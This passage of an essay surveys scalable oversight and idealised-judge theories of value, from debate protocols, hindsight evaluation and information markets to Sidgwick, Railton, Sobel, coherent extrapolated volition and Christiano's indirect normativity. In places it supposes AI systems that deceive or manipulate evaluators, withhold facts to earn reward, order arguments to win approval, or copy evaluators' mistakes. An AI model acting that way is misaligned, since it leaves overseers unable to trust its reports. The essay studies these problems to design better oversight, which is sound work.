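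Suppose the estimator gives each of the 1,000 steps a 99 percent chance of being true. If the steps are independent and the conclusion needs all of them, the conclusion's probability is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004 percent. A prover who doesn't know where the flaw is can't show that any particular estimate is wrong, so the obfuscated argument fails.

Some good arguments fail too. If an argument has a thousand steps and each has a 99.99 percent chance of being true, the conclusion has a 90 percent chance, but at 99.9 percent per step this falls to 37 percent. Hardly anyone could tell whether a single step's chance was 99.99 or 99.9 percent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee success to an honest prover only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the steps don't much change the probability of the conclusion. For example, if five independent lines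 of evidence each have an 80 percent chance of being sound and any one of them is enough, the conclusion is almost certain, and lowering each chance to 70 percent makes hardly any difference.

An honest estimator can beat a false argument on average even if the argument is unstable, and it needs only about as much computation as the prover. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because of how it defined stability. A July 2026 version corrects this. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) continues the work with a protocol designed to do as well as possible on each question.

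The method should reject a deceptive case for the fifty-year plan, but it might also reject an honest one. Even an honest case can be unstable, because forecasts often depend on a long series of steps that must all go right, such as the new homes opening on time, the staff staying in their jobs and the taxes bringing in enough money. Rejecting an honest case is a safer mistake than accepting a deceptive one, as long as the country can manage without the plan. The planners could also make their case more stable by adding backups.

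### Asking the people who will live there

The people living in year thirty will know much better than today's voters what the care homes are like. It may therefore seem sensible for the AI to predict what they will say and choose the plan they will like most. This is hindsight evaluation, which judges a future by what the people living in it say. A referendum held before the plan begins is foresight evaluation, because voters judge a predicted future before anyone acts to bring it about. In the notation used earlier, the scores are:

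hindsight: score(f) = V_f(f)

foresight: score(f) = V_now(U(D(f)))

Here V_f is the verdict of the people who live in future f. An AI can raise its hindsight score by improving people's lives or by making people easier to please, which changes V_f.

Christiano and colleagues illustrate this in their report on latent knowledge. Someone watches a ten-second advertisement chosen by a brilliant marketer who wants as many paperclips in the world as possible. Five years later, the viewer thinks paperclips are wonderful and devotes their time to making them. Judged in hindsight, the advertisement was a great success, because the viewer is delighted with the result. But the viewer would have refused this future if someone had described it to them beforehand. Christiano and his colleagues therefore want the judges to be outside the world they are judging, so that manipulating the people in that world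 can't raise its score.

Foresight works here because a life of making paperclips is obviously strange. With a subtler change, the viewer could study each step of their later thinking and find nothing wrong with it. Christiano and his co-authors suggest comparing many possible futures. The viewer could have seen any of many advertisements and has no reason today to prefer one over another. If 999 of 1,000 possible future versions of the viewer think the paperclip life is bad, the one that disagrees is suspect, even if nobody understands how its advertisement worked.

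They also give a case where this comparison goes wrong. Suppose people slowly go mad in most atmospheres and stay sane only in the one they normally breathe. If an AI considers many possible atmospheres, the sane people are the unusual ones, and the comparison favours madness. Christiano and his co-authors would therefore give extra weight to conditions similar to the ones people are adapted to. They say making this idea precise will take much more work.

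### One day at a time

Foresight also brings back the original difficulty, because today's voters have to understand a description of year thirty. Christiano and his co-authors suggest having today's person judge only the next 24 hours and a later person judge what comes after that.

The AI predicts many possible versions of the person one day from now and honestly answers plain factual questions about them, such as whether they have eaten and are safe. Today's person picks the version they would most trust to decide next. The AI then predicts whom that version would pick for the day after, and so on. Each person will usually pick a later version of themselves, but they can pick someone wiser. After very many steps, the last person in the series may understand matters that nobody understands today. The AI acts today on what it predicts this last person would want.

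The AI wouldn't need to predict in detail what somebody so distant would think. It could guess that later people will want to be alive, free to think and able to carry out whatever they decide. So it would keep people safe, gather resources and influence for them to use later, and leave the difficult questions open until they have worked out the answers. This works only if AI systems can gather that influence without harming people and will give it up when people ask.

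Small errors could add up. If each yearly choice had a 1 percent chance of handing the decision to somebody the original voters wouldn't trust, and nobody corrected the mistake, the chance of at least one such error in fifty years would be 39 percent. Christiano and his co-authors compare the process to a bucket brigade, a line of people passing buckets to a fire. They accept the risk because people already make choices today that affect who they will be tomorrow, and hope that their future selves will choose well.

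Such a scheme can end up relying on hindsight without anyone intending it. Suppose that in year thirty there are new technologies, new beliefs and families organised in ways that baffle today's voters, and the people there look happy. Today's voters can't tell whether things have gone well or somebody has manipulated those people into being content, so they may take those people's word for it. The most successful manipulation then gets the highest score, as it did with the paperclips.

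The same thing happens if the description consists mostly of reports written by people in the future. In an extreme case, the AI shows today's voters only a review of life in year thirty, written by someone living then. The voters are nominally using foresight, but they can only repeat the reviewer's verdict. Having people in one strange future judge another doesn't help much, since they may find it just as baffling.

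One reply is that people should judge only one year ahead, so that nobody has to judge a baffling future. People in year 29 can judge whether year 30 looks good, people in year 28 have already judged year 29, and so on back to the present. Each judgement is much like an ordinary decision about what to do tomorrow. People's wisdom doesn't have to keep pace with the AI's abilities, because the AI protects them while they take their time. They could also decide in advance which influences to let into their lives, instead of trying to recognise every kind of manipulation. However, it may be hard to separate ordinary social pressures from those an AI has created.

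This is a good reply if life changes slowly enough for next year to be recognisable. If AI makes the world change very quickly, a year could be too long a step. A country that insisted on smaller steps might fall behind one that didn't, which is why Christiano and his co-authors want cautious people to be able to stay competitive. The reply is also a reason not to approve fifty years of anything in one vote. A plan that nobody can reverse after year thirty takes the decision away from later judges, who will know much more about it. Yearly votes would keep the decision open, but a series of reasonable steps could still lead to a country that the first voters would have refused.

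### Facts about facts

Any judge, now or later, depends on the facts they are given, and a single true fact can make their decision worse. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) gives the example of someone who thinks an event has a 10 percent chance of happening. One true fact raises their estimate to 40 percent, and a second true fact lowers it to 20 percent.

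The event could be the closure of a village care home. The first fact is that the home lost money last year, and the further fact is that the government has guaranteed its debts. A common way to score forecasts gives the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster assigned to what actually happens. If 20 percent is the best estimate given all the facts, the expected scores are:

| What the villager knows | Forecast of closure | Expected score |
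|---|---|---|
| Neither fact | 10% | −0.545 |
| The loss | 40% | −0.592 |
| The loss and the guarantee | 20% | −0.500 |

Scores closer to zero are better, so a villager who knows only about the loss forecasts worse than one who knows neither fact. She won't realise this, because the news seems very useful to her. If she paid for information according to how much it seemed to improve her forecast, a seller would earn about seven times as much by telling her only about the loss as by telling her both facts. A seller who knows both facts therefore has a reason to keep quiet about the guarantee, and so does an AI that people reward for being informative.

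Buying information is awkward because buyers can't tell what a fact is worth before seeing it, and no longer need to buy it once they have. A proposal called the Information Bazaar gets around this by having an AI agent inspect the information for the buyer and decide whether to purchase it. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh object that the agent may still not know about the guarantee.

They therefore let the agent ask the market for help with its own decision. When a seller offers the news about the loss, the agent asks whether that news is worth buying, and another seller can offer the fact about the guarantee. Another agent inspects this second offer and can ask the same question about it, and so on, down to a fixed depth. The agents then buy in order, starting from the deepest level.

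The agents can choose badly if they discard information they have bought. In another of the paper's examples, someone can eat raw beans, rice or boiled beans. Boiled beans are the healthiest, rice is less healthy, and raw beans are poisonous. Sellers first offer the facts that beans are toxic and that rice is unhealthy. One level deeper, a seller offers the fact that boiling removes the toxins. If the agents use the fact about boiling only to choose which of the earlier facts to buy and then discard it, the person avoids beans and eats rice. If they keep it until the meal, the person eats boiled beans.

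Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that a perfectly rational buyer, before seeing any offers, would expect to do at least as well with this procedure as with any other that limits each decision to information the buyer has paid for. Real voters and AI agents aren't perfectly rational, so the theorem describes an ideal that they may not reach. A market could still be a good way to collect missing facts about the plan, because it would pay the plan's critics for context that the describer left out.

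The paper proposes a related scheme for training AI systems, in which copies of a model take turns adding information. At the end, an evaluator who has seen everything rewards each copy for how much its contribution improved the decision. This sometimes fails. Suppose one copy could give a true and useful fact, another could easily counter it with a misleading one, and answering the second copy would take 100 units of effort. The first copy then withholds the fact. The referendum would have this problem too, since a critic can misrepresent a complicated benefit in one sentence, and answering that sentence can take ten pages.

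### How much explaining agreement takes

All these methods assume that an AI and a person can pass enough information between them. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, calculates how many messages this might take. In the simplest case, a human and an AI want to estimate the same quantity, such as how good an outcome will be. They succeed if their estimates end up within ε of each other with a probability above 1 − δ. If D is the number of possible states of the world that bear on the question, the number of messages they need is at most of the order of:

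D + 1/(ε²δ²)

An earlier result for people who start with the same beliefs about how likely each state is doesn't depend on D. Without shared starting beliefs, D matters, and it can be very large. If the plan involves fifty independent yes-or-no questions, D is about a quadrillion, and sending that many messages at one a second would take more than 30 million years, even if both sides reason perfectly and never misunderstand each other. Nayebi finds that the task can take exponentially longer with limited reasoning and noisy messages.

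These figures are upper limits for a method that has to work on any problem, so a voter and an AI might agree about a particular plan much sooner. Voters also don't need to agree with the AI about everything to choose between yes and no. But Nayebi proves lower limits too, which show that no method can reach agreement quickly when the number of tasks or participants grows exponentially. He recommends keeping the set of possibilities small, which is another argument for asking voters about one year or one policy at a time. The two sides can agree because the AI has talked the human into a mistake, so agreement doesn't prove that a decision is good.

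### Correcting for a known misunderstanding

If voters will always misunderstand something, perhaps an analyst could work out what they misunderstood and allow for it. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe when this is possible. They assume that people judge an outcome by its features and give each feature a fixed weight. Let t(f) be the list of features that a future f really has, b(d) the list that a person believes it has after seeing the description d, and w the person's weights. Then:

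the person's rating = w · b(d)

the true value to that person = w · t(f)

Suppose a voter cares about only two features of a plan, a new railway and an AI that hears appeals against its own decisions. Plan A has both, but she notices only the railway and rates the plan +2. An analyst who knows what she noticed can infer that the railway is worth +2 to her, but not how she feels about the AI hearing appeals, because she would have given the same rating even if she loved the idea. She then reads about plan B, which has only the AI hearing appeals. This time she notices it, and she rates the plan −5. The analyst can now infer that plan A is worth 2 − 5 = −3 to her, although she approved it.

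In general, the correction works if the true features of every possible future are a weighted sum of the features that the person has recognised in the examples:

t(f) = z₁b(d₁) + z₂b(d₂) + … + zₙb(dₙ)

Lang and Forré call a model that allows the correction "complete". They give a similar example with computer code. If an evaluator never notices a security flaw in the examples, the ratings are compatible with the evaluator wanting security flaws, and an AI that learns from those ratings could start producing them. Adding one example in which the evaluator notices a flaw fixes this, even if the evaluator still overlooks the flaw elsewhere.

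So a person doesn't have to understand every description correctly, but must recognise each important feature in at least one of them. The analyst has to know what the plan would really bring about and what the voter believed about it. Lang and Forré accept that nobody could specify a person's beliefs exactly, and propose using AI models to build an approximation rich enough to contain them. They haven't tested this on real people. The assumption of fixed weights is also doubtful, because some features matter only in combination, as when the same AI allocates care-home places and hears the appeals. Someone would have to think of including that combination as a feature of its own.

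## Replacing the real reader with an ideally informed one

An AI might not need real voters to understand the fifty-year plan if it could predict what they would say once they understood it. Suppose a voter called Ruth stopped reading at page nine of sixty. The AI could predict whether she would approve if she knew every relevant fact and could think for as long as she liked. If it predicted approval, it would count a yes. Survey estimates of how a better-informed public would vote rest on a similar idea.

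The better-informed Ruth is an idealised judge, a real person imagined with more knowledge, time or reasoning ability. Philosophers used such judges to define what is good for a person long before anyone proposed using one to guide an AI.

### From Sidgwick to Railton

People sometimes want things that would harm them. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (Luke Muehlhauser and crazy88, 2013) gives the example of someone who wants to drink from a glass because they think it contains water, when it contains bleach. On a full-information theory, what is good for a person is what they would want if fully informed, so drinking the bleach isn't good for them.

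Henry Sidgwick considered a definition of this kind in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). On this definition, a man's future good is what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw all the consequences of every course open to him and could imagine them adequately. Imagination is needed as well as foresight because Ruth might know that her mother will share a room and still fail to imagine what the nights will be like. Sidgwick didn't settle on this definition, because he thought calling something a person's good also implies that it is reasonable to aim at it.

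John Rawls applied the idea to whole lives in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). On his account, a person's good is the plan of life they would choose after carefully reviewing all the relevant facts and what it would be like to carry out each plan. Rawls accepted that this could give odd results. He imagined an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass, and concluded that counting grass is good for this man if he would still choose it after this review.

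Richard Brandt turned the definition into a procedure in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). The person brings the relevant facts to mind repeatedly, vividly and at the right moments, and finds out which desires survive. Brandt called this cognitive psychotherapy, and a desire rational if it would survive it. He allowed only logic and the facts available to the science of the person's day, and ruled out praise, blame and rewards from other people.

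But a fully informed person has different needs from an ordinary one. Muehlhauser and crazy88 imagine someone who wants to see a film. It would be good for them to look up when it starts, but their fully informed counterpart already knows and has no wish to look it up. Similarly, a fully informed Ruth would have no use for a public archive about the plan, though the real Ruth might badly need one.

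Peter Railton's definition, in *Facts and Values* (1986), avoids this problem. A person's good is "what he would want himself to want" if he considered his actual situation with full and vivid information and made no errors of reasoning. The difference is in whose life the informed self is asked about:

earlier versions: good for Ruth = what informed Ruth would want

Railton: good for Ruth = what informed Ruth would want the real Ruth to want

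Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and longs for a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the real Lonnie to want clear fluids. In the referendum, informed Ruth might happily live under rules that only an expert could follow, but Railton asks what she would want the real Ruth to want, and the real Ruth isn't an expert.

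### Learning about a life from reports

To give this advice, informed Ruth has to know what many different lives would be like for Ruth. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) considered two ways informed Ruth could learn this, by report and by experience, and concluded that the whole approach is unworkable.

On the report model, informed Ruth keeps her own personality and receives accurate, vivid accounts of each life. Sobel objects that people can learn some things about a life only by living it. Ruth could read everything written about children who grow up with an AI running the household and still not know how that life feels to someone who has never known anything else. If that feeling helps make the life good or bad, even very long accounts leave out something she needs to compare the lives.

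The objection is weaker for terrible lives. Hardly anyone needs to live through a year of constant pain to know that they would hate it. Reports might therefore be enough for Russell's weaker claim, which only requires people to recognise a catastrophe. They are less likely to be enough when both lives are tolerable and differ mainly in what Ruth would come to care about.

### Learning by living every life

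Informed Ruth could instead live the lives herself, one after another. Russell's two films come close to this, since they are detailed enough to amount to experience. But someone who watches the second film has already lived through the first. Sobel's example is an Amish person who knows nothing of other ways of life. After trying them, this person can no longer experience what it is like to be Amish and never have tried them. Living the lives in a different order could also produce a judge with different tastes, and ten lives can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways.

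The most plausible version of the experience model uses amnesia. Informed Ruth lives one life, forgets it, lives the next, and gets all her memories back at the end. Muehlhauser and crazy88 set out Sobel's objections, including that when the memories return, Ruth sees each life from her new point of view, which may be nothing like the one she had at the time. Remembering a life of quiet faith after living as a cynic is different from having the faith, so she may not be able to judge that life fairly.

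The process might also drive her mad. Requiring the judge to be sane may not help, because anyone similar enough to Ruth to speak for her might go mad too, leaving no suitable judge.

Even a sane judge's outlook would change over time, so an informed Ruth could contradict herself a year later. Picking one of her verdicts looks arbitrary. Combining them requires a rule for weighing one against another, and it isn't clear where that rule would come from.

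Sobel's last worry is that informed Ruth might decide the real Ruth would be better off dead. Someone used to near-perfect understanding could see ordinary life the way Ruth would see her own life after severe brain damage. The verdict might then reflect the contrast between the two conditions and have little to do with how good the real Ruth's life is.

### Why listen to someone so different?

Connie Rosati asked in 1995 why the real person should listen to such an adviser, even if one could exist. As Norlin (1995) explains in a review of her article, Rosati starts from the idea that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about.

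Suppose Ruth freely tells her friends their faults. To understand fully what this does, an ideally informed version of Ruth must be able to feel her friends' discomfort. If the real Ruth lacks that empathy, she may not care about the wishes of someone who has it. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and learns that an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of himself wants him to order chocolate pie. Rosati requires only that people would care about their good in ordinary good conditions, when they are calm and have the available information, not that they care at every moment.

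Her second argument is that the idea of such an adviser is incoherent. Unlike a choice between two flavours of ice cream, a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of determined obtuseness decides which sensibilities a person will develop. To fully appreciate both lives, the adviser would have to change so completely from one to the other that she would have no personality of her own with which to prefer either.

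Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that such an adviser is very hard to imagine, not that she is impossible. But Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, thinks Rosati's argument, which he also finds in Sobel, succeeds against Railton's theory as it stands.

Don Loeb raised a similar doubt in 1995, arguing that the fully informed counterpart would be so unlike the real person that it is hard to see why the counterpart's wishes should count, even its wishes on that person's behalf. He also objected to Brandt's decision to limit the counterpart's knowledge to the science of the day, because what is good for someone would then depend on what researchers had happened to discover.

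Two replies address Rosati's first argument. Sarch (2011) examined her five arguments for the view that something can benefit a person only if that person is capable of caring about it, and concluded that none succeeds. If he is right, the real Ruth's indifference doesn't show that her adviser is wrong. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, counts people's ideals among their motivations. If Ruth already wishes she were more sympathetic, a more sympathetic Ruth isn't a stranger to her. Beaulieu's reply works for changes that Ruth would welcome, but full information might bring many that she wouldn't.

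David Velleman's objection in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988) applies even to a judge whose personality never changes. People can represent the same facts in many ways, and what they want depends on which representation they use. One vivid and accurate picture of the railway closure shows an empty train arriving at an empty platform, while another shows a pensioner who can no longer get to the hospital. Asking for the most vivid picture doesn't settle which to use. An idealised judge with all the facts may therefore still be open to the framing effects that affect real voters.

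### Why improve the judge at all?

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asked what reason full-information theorists have for moving from actual desires to informed ones. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, explains the argument with Enoch's example of a watch. Someone who wants to know the time should check that the watch has a good battery, because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, every reading would be right and a new battery would improve nothing. Full-information theorists think that desires make things good for a person rather than detect what is already good, so Enoch sees no reason for them to prefer informed desires to actual ones.

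Defenders of informed desire could answer that informed desires give more believable results, but Enoch thinks a theory needs a further reason behind it. They could also point out that people already trust their desires more when they know what they are choosing. Enoch replies that people do this because they assume, rightly or wrongly, that there are independent facts about value to discover. He accepts that his argument does not count against philosophers who openly want to revise the ordinary idea of value, as several well-known defenders of informed desire do.

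Sobel, who had attacked full-information theories in 1994, defended the use of informed desires against Enoch. He argued that a desire should count only if it responds to what the option is really like. He compared this to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers might cleanse the person's palate between flavours, make sure they are equally hungry each time, and vary the order. These precautions ensure that the person is responding to the ice cream and not to a lingering taste of toothpaste. They make sense even though nobody has to know the right answer in advance and the winning flavour is best for that person only because they like it most.

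This is a good answer, but it justifies only part of what people want from an idealised judge. It gives a reason to correct Ruth's picture of the plan, but not to make her cleverer, kinder or more patient, except where she needs those qualities to see the plan accurately.

Mark Murphy dropped the idealisation and defended a theory based on actual desires in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (1999). The glass of bleach needn't refute such a theory, because the drinker actually wants water and bleach doesn't satisfy that desire. For the fifty-year plan, the AI would have to know what Ruth wants and whether the plan would deliver it, but it wouldn't have to imagine an ideally informed Ruth and predict her verdict.

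Ruth's actual desires are less helpful for judging things she has never wanted. In Sobel's example, someone who has never tasted pineapple may have no desire to eat it, but if they would love it, eating some would apparently benefit them. Much of year thirty could be like this, because today's voters have no desires about institutions that nobody has invented yet.

### Experiences that people can't assess beforehand

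L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) is about choices that can transform the person who makes them. Some experiences teach people things they can't learn in any other way, and some also change what people care about. Becoming a parent often does both, whereas tasting pineapple quickly shows people what it tastes like and leaves them much the same. Paul also asks readers to imagine that they could become vampires. All their friends have done it and love it, but say that no human can understand what it is like.

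Paul argues that people can't make such choices in the usual way, by imagining each outcome and judging how much they would value it. They can't imagine the outcome well enough, and it may change the values they would use to judge it. More information about probabilities can help when people misjudge a risk because they have seen too few examples, but it wouldn't solve this problem. Paul suggests that people can instead ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like.

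Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa replied in *Expecting the Unexpected* (2015) that people can form reasonable expectations about an experience without knowing what it is like. If 90 percent of people like Ruth reported that they were glad to have let an AI run their household, she would have good reason to expect that she would be too.

But the experience may have changed what those people wanted. This problem with hindsight evaluation also applies to an idealised judge. Before the experience, informed Ruth lacks a fact she needs. Afterwards she has it, but the experience may also have changed her values, and it isn't obvious that either version of her should decide for the other.

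### Settling for less than full information

Many of these objections depend on the judge knowing everything. Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments don't apply to a theory based only on what people would want if they knew as much as they are capable of knowing. He suspects that Rosati might accept such a theory.

Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, defends a theory of this more modest kind. He distinguishes between actual, informed and ideal preferences. Informed preferences are those people can form with accurate information and considered judgement, while ideal preferences are those they would have with complete information and unlimited mental abilities. He calls the ideal version "extreme (and untenable)" and argues that the criticisms by Sobel, Rosati and Loeb count against it but not against the informed one.

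He also answers the complaint that people have no consistent "inner rational agent" whose preferences an economist could recover, saying that his theory doesn't need one. He illustrates this with a criterion from the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, under which one option is clearly better than another if people never choose the second when the first is available. When the choice changes with the circumstances and no demonstrable mistake explains why, the economist leaves the question open. If someone would pay between £20 and £35 for a train ticket, depending on how the seller words the offer, the economist can report that range. The rule that a plan must win under every fair description is similarly cautious.

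Fumagalli's theory has no adviser, so it avoids the problem of the strange adviser. But it also gives up most of what idealisation seemed to offer the approval test. People turned to an idealised judge because real voters couldn't take in enough, and Ruth's informed preference still depends on how much she can take in, because it must be one she can form.

Shemmer ends up close to this position after trying to repair Railton's theory. He objects that Railton gives the informed self no standard for deciding what to want for the real one. A man might want his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, but that doesn't make cleaning good for the neighbour. Railton can't require the informed self to be benevolent, because benevolence means wanting what is good for someone, and that is what the theory is supposed to define.

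Shemmer rejects three readings and settles on a fourth, which he finds coherent. On this reading, the informed self may want something for the real person only if it would be reasonable for that person to accept the advice. There must be a justification that the person, or someone they have good reason to trust, could follow. Without one, he thinks, the advice becomes an imposition.

If a man is about to drink petrol that he takes for gin, his informed self's advice to stop passes easily, because anybody could test the liquid. The advice fails if the man wants to see a good action film and his informed self, who has seen the latest Bond film and hated the experience, wishes he would go to a drama instead. The Bond film really is a good action film, so nothing the man could find out beforehand would justify the change. He goes to it and has a terrible time, though he would have enjoyed the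 drama. Most people would say that the drama was better for him, but that doesn't follow from Shemmer's version of the theory.

In a more serious case, a man hates gay people. His informed self has spent two weeks stuck on an island with a gay man, has lost the hatred, and thinks the real man would be much happier without it. The real man would only conclude that his informed self was confused or bewitched. Again, the change can't count as good for him under the theory.

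Shemmer concludes that people must either give up the theory or revise their intuitions about what is good for them. His version can avoid the argument that the adviser is incoherent, and it partly meets the worry about authority, since the advice has to make sense from the real person's point of view. But it can draw only on what people already want, or have good reason to want, and on facts that somebody could check. If the AI told Ruth that her informed self approves of the plan, Shemmer's condition would require that someone she trusts be able to follow why, and that person would need to understand much of the plan.

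### Coherent extrapolated volition

Alignment researchers turned to idealised judges because they had no reliable way to write down human values. Yudkowsky (2004) made the best-known proposal in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. Muehlhauser and Helm later recommended ideal preference theories as a promising basis for a machine's ethics because human values are complex and hard to specify.

Yudkowsky's simplest example is Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his "volition". Fred's volition on how to write the code of an AI is much harder to work out, especially if he comes from a society that has never heard of computers. He would need years of study, and today's Fred might not recognise the person he became.

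Yudkowsky wanted an AI to do this for all of humanity. Coherent extrapolated volition is "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people we want to be, and had grown up further together. The AI would act on the wishes these imagined people share. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* adds that they would consider all the arguments, know themselves perfectly, and have better self-control. Nearly everybody might then agree that they don't want an AI to turn them into paperclips, even if they still disagreed about pizza toppings.

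Yudkowsky describes three ways an extrapolation can become unreliable. Spread is unpredictability. Suppose the AI follows 1,000 possible courses of Ruth's reflection, and she approves the plan in 620 of them. Her answer then depends heavily on which course her thinking happens to take, so the 62 percent shouldn't be treated as a vote. Muddle is inconsistency, as when Ruth would object to the plan if she got it and also object if she didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the verdict to today's Ruth. At a short distance she would readily agree once she heard the explanation, and at a long distance she would find the verdict incomprehensible.

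Yudkowsky argues that spread and distance should weaken an approval much more than a refusal. If people's distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons no one today can grasp, that is a poor reason to fill everybody's life with cheesecake but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecake that exists. An AI following this advice might need 950 approvals in 1,000 before acting on Ruth's behalf and treat 200 refusals as a reason to stop, so it would stop if there were 380. If humanity's wishes prove too chaotic to extrapolate, Yudkowsky wants the attempt to fail visibly and safely, without the AI guessing.

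Muehlhauser and crazy88 asked whether Sobel's objections also defeat this proposal. They think the proposal has to meet a lower standard than a philosophical definition of a person's good, which must be right in every case. An extrapolation only has to give an AI enough information about people's values to produce a good result.

One proposal is a parliament, based on an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The AI would simulate many versions of Ruth who had developed along different paths, and some of them would vote and trade with one another. This would combine Ruth's many voices without requiring anyone to live every life and forget it. But the members might still think that the real Ruth would be better off dead, and no member could compare her own life with all the others. If most paths led to madness, a parliament chosen at random could produce "a vote by the mad". And if the simulations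 were detailed enough, their makers might have moral duties towards them.

A commenter on the post explains the technical hope behind the proposal. If an AI could separate Ruth's basic values from her beliefs, it could keep the values, replace her beliefs with its own better ones, and see what she would decide. This would solve the bleach problem immediately. But the commenter warns that the separation wouldn't be simple, because an accurate model of how a person decides would be very messy.

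### Christiano's simulated deliberation

Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* puts the general idea into symbols. The value of a possible world w is how good a person would judge it after idealised reflection:

U(w) = the person's judgement of w after an ideal process of reflection

The AI would then take the action a with the highest expected value:

a* = argmax E[U(w) | do(a)]

The difficult part is defining "after an ideal process of reflection" precisely enough for a machine. Christiano (2012) tried to do this with mathematics alone in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. Researchers would record a large amount of data about a real person's brain. A formal definition would then pick out the simplest programs that reproduce the data and treat them as a model of the person. The model would deliberate in a simulated environment, with an extremely powerful computer and as much time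 as it needed. The simulated person could study, run experiments and create other minds to consult, and would then produce a rule for scoring futures. The AI would try to bring about futures that score well.

No one could carry out this calculation, so the AI would estimate the result, as a mathematician can estimate a sum without adding up every term.

The simulated person doesn't have to live every possible life, so Sobel's amnesia problem needn't arise. Rosati's question still applies, because the person who writes the scoring rule after a thousand years of simulated thought may have little in common with the person whose brain the researchers recorded. Christiano's later agent reduces this problem by relying on what Hugh would think after only a few hours.

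The search for the model could also go wrong. In a 2016 essay, *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, Christiano argued that some very simple programs might contain whole civilisations. Their inhabitants could reproduce the data that a search was looking for, so that the search would pick their program and they could control the program's later output. The definition might then select a program that matches Ruth's brain data perfectly but scores futures to suit someone else. Christiano called the 2012 proposal an inadequate solution. He claimed only that, to his knowledge, it was the first precise goal that didn't obviously lead to terrible results.

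### Good arguments and effective ones

Any judge who reflects for long enough will come across arguments and experiences that change her mind without giving her a good reason to. In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), Allan Gibbard gives the example of someone who vividly imagines what happens inside other people's bodies during a meal, and who might never want to eat with others again. Nothing they imagined would be false, and Brandt's ban on praise and blame wouldn't exclude the exercise. But few people would say that it had revealed a good reason to avoid eating with others.

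Factual claims and mathematics can be judged by a standard other than whether they persuade. An argument is valid if true premises can't lead to a false conclusion. A checker can apply this test to a proof that the plan provides enough care-home places, whether or not Ruth finds the proof convincing. No comparable checker exists for an argument that loneliness matters less than safety.

Enoch's question becomes a practical problem here. If informed Ruth's approval makes the plan good for her, an argument that wins her approval can't have led her to the wrong answer, however it worked, so calling it manipulative requires another standard. If her approval is only evidence that the plan is good, an argument can lead her to the wrong answer, but someone has to explain what kind of reflection leads towards the right one.

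The problem is worse if the AI chooses what informed Ruth hears. Twenty honest considerations can be presented in about 2.4 quintillion orders, and an AI that wanted her approval would have to find only one that produced it. The designers could require the AI to choose orders at random and report how often each verdict came out. This would expose a verdict that depended on a particular order, but it wouldn't expose a manipulative argument that won Ruth over whatever the order.

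A possible test is whether the same method could have persuaded Ruth of the opposite. Flattery and sleep deprivation would fail, because they can make people accept almost anything. But some respectable influences would fail too. A mother who loves her daughter would have loved a different child just as much, and nobody thinks this discredits her love. The test would also miss an appealing but corrupt idea that pushes people in only one direction.

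Alternatively, the real Ruth could decide which influences her informed self may be exposed to. Yudkowsky's definition includes a similar condition, that the AI should count only the desires people would want it to count. Ruth might allow long visits to care homes and debates with the plan's critics, and forbid drugs, flattery and isolation. She could be wrong about some of these, and her informed self might choose better rules, but the AI can't ask informed Ruth until it has decided how to inform her. It could start with rules the real Ruth understands and let her revise them in small steps, as in the scheme where people judge one day at a time.

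### Who checks the idealised judge?

Suppose the AI announces that informed Ruth approves of the fifty-year plan. Idealisation has removed one gap, because informed Ruth is supposed to understand everything. It has opened another between her verdict and the voters, who never meet her:

f → V*(f) → the AI's report of V* → real people

V* is informed Ruth's verdict on the future f. Before relying on a report of this verdict, the real Ruth would want to know that the model resembles her, that the facts it received are true, that no argument manipulated it, and that the AI predicted its verdict honestly. If the AI knows that staff will fill in the care-home surveys but doesn't tell the model, the verdict will be no better than a deceived voter's.

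Checking all this could still be easier than understanding the plan. The organisers would have to approve the method only once, and could then use it on many plans. They could also test it, for example by having the AI predict how each of 1,000 voters would judge the plan after a month of paid study, and keeping the predictions sealed while the voters studied. If 62 percent of the voters then approved, someone who guessed yes every time would be right 620 times, so 930 correct predictions would be impressive.

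That result would support predictions about a month of study, but it would give much weaker support to predictions about a thousand years of reflection, which no one can observe. It also couldn't reveal facts that the voters missed during the month, because the test, like the training of the diamond's reporter, would reward an AI for copying people's mistakes. Even perfect predictions of what the informed Ruth would say wouldn't answer Rosati's objection, because they wouldn't show why it should matter to the real Ruth.

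Yudkowsky considered having a person, the "Last Judge", look at the extrapolated future and answer only yes or no before the AI acts on it. He worried that the judge would reject a good future because it was strange. Many Americans of 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000, and he thinks that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. The judge might also accept a siren world. Leaving out the judge avoids both mistakes but means trusting the extrapolation completely. Yudkowsky didn't decide whether to include the judge. His general safety rule was not to trust any part of the system until people had seen it work better than they do.

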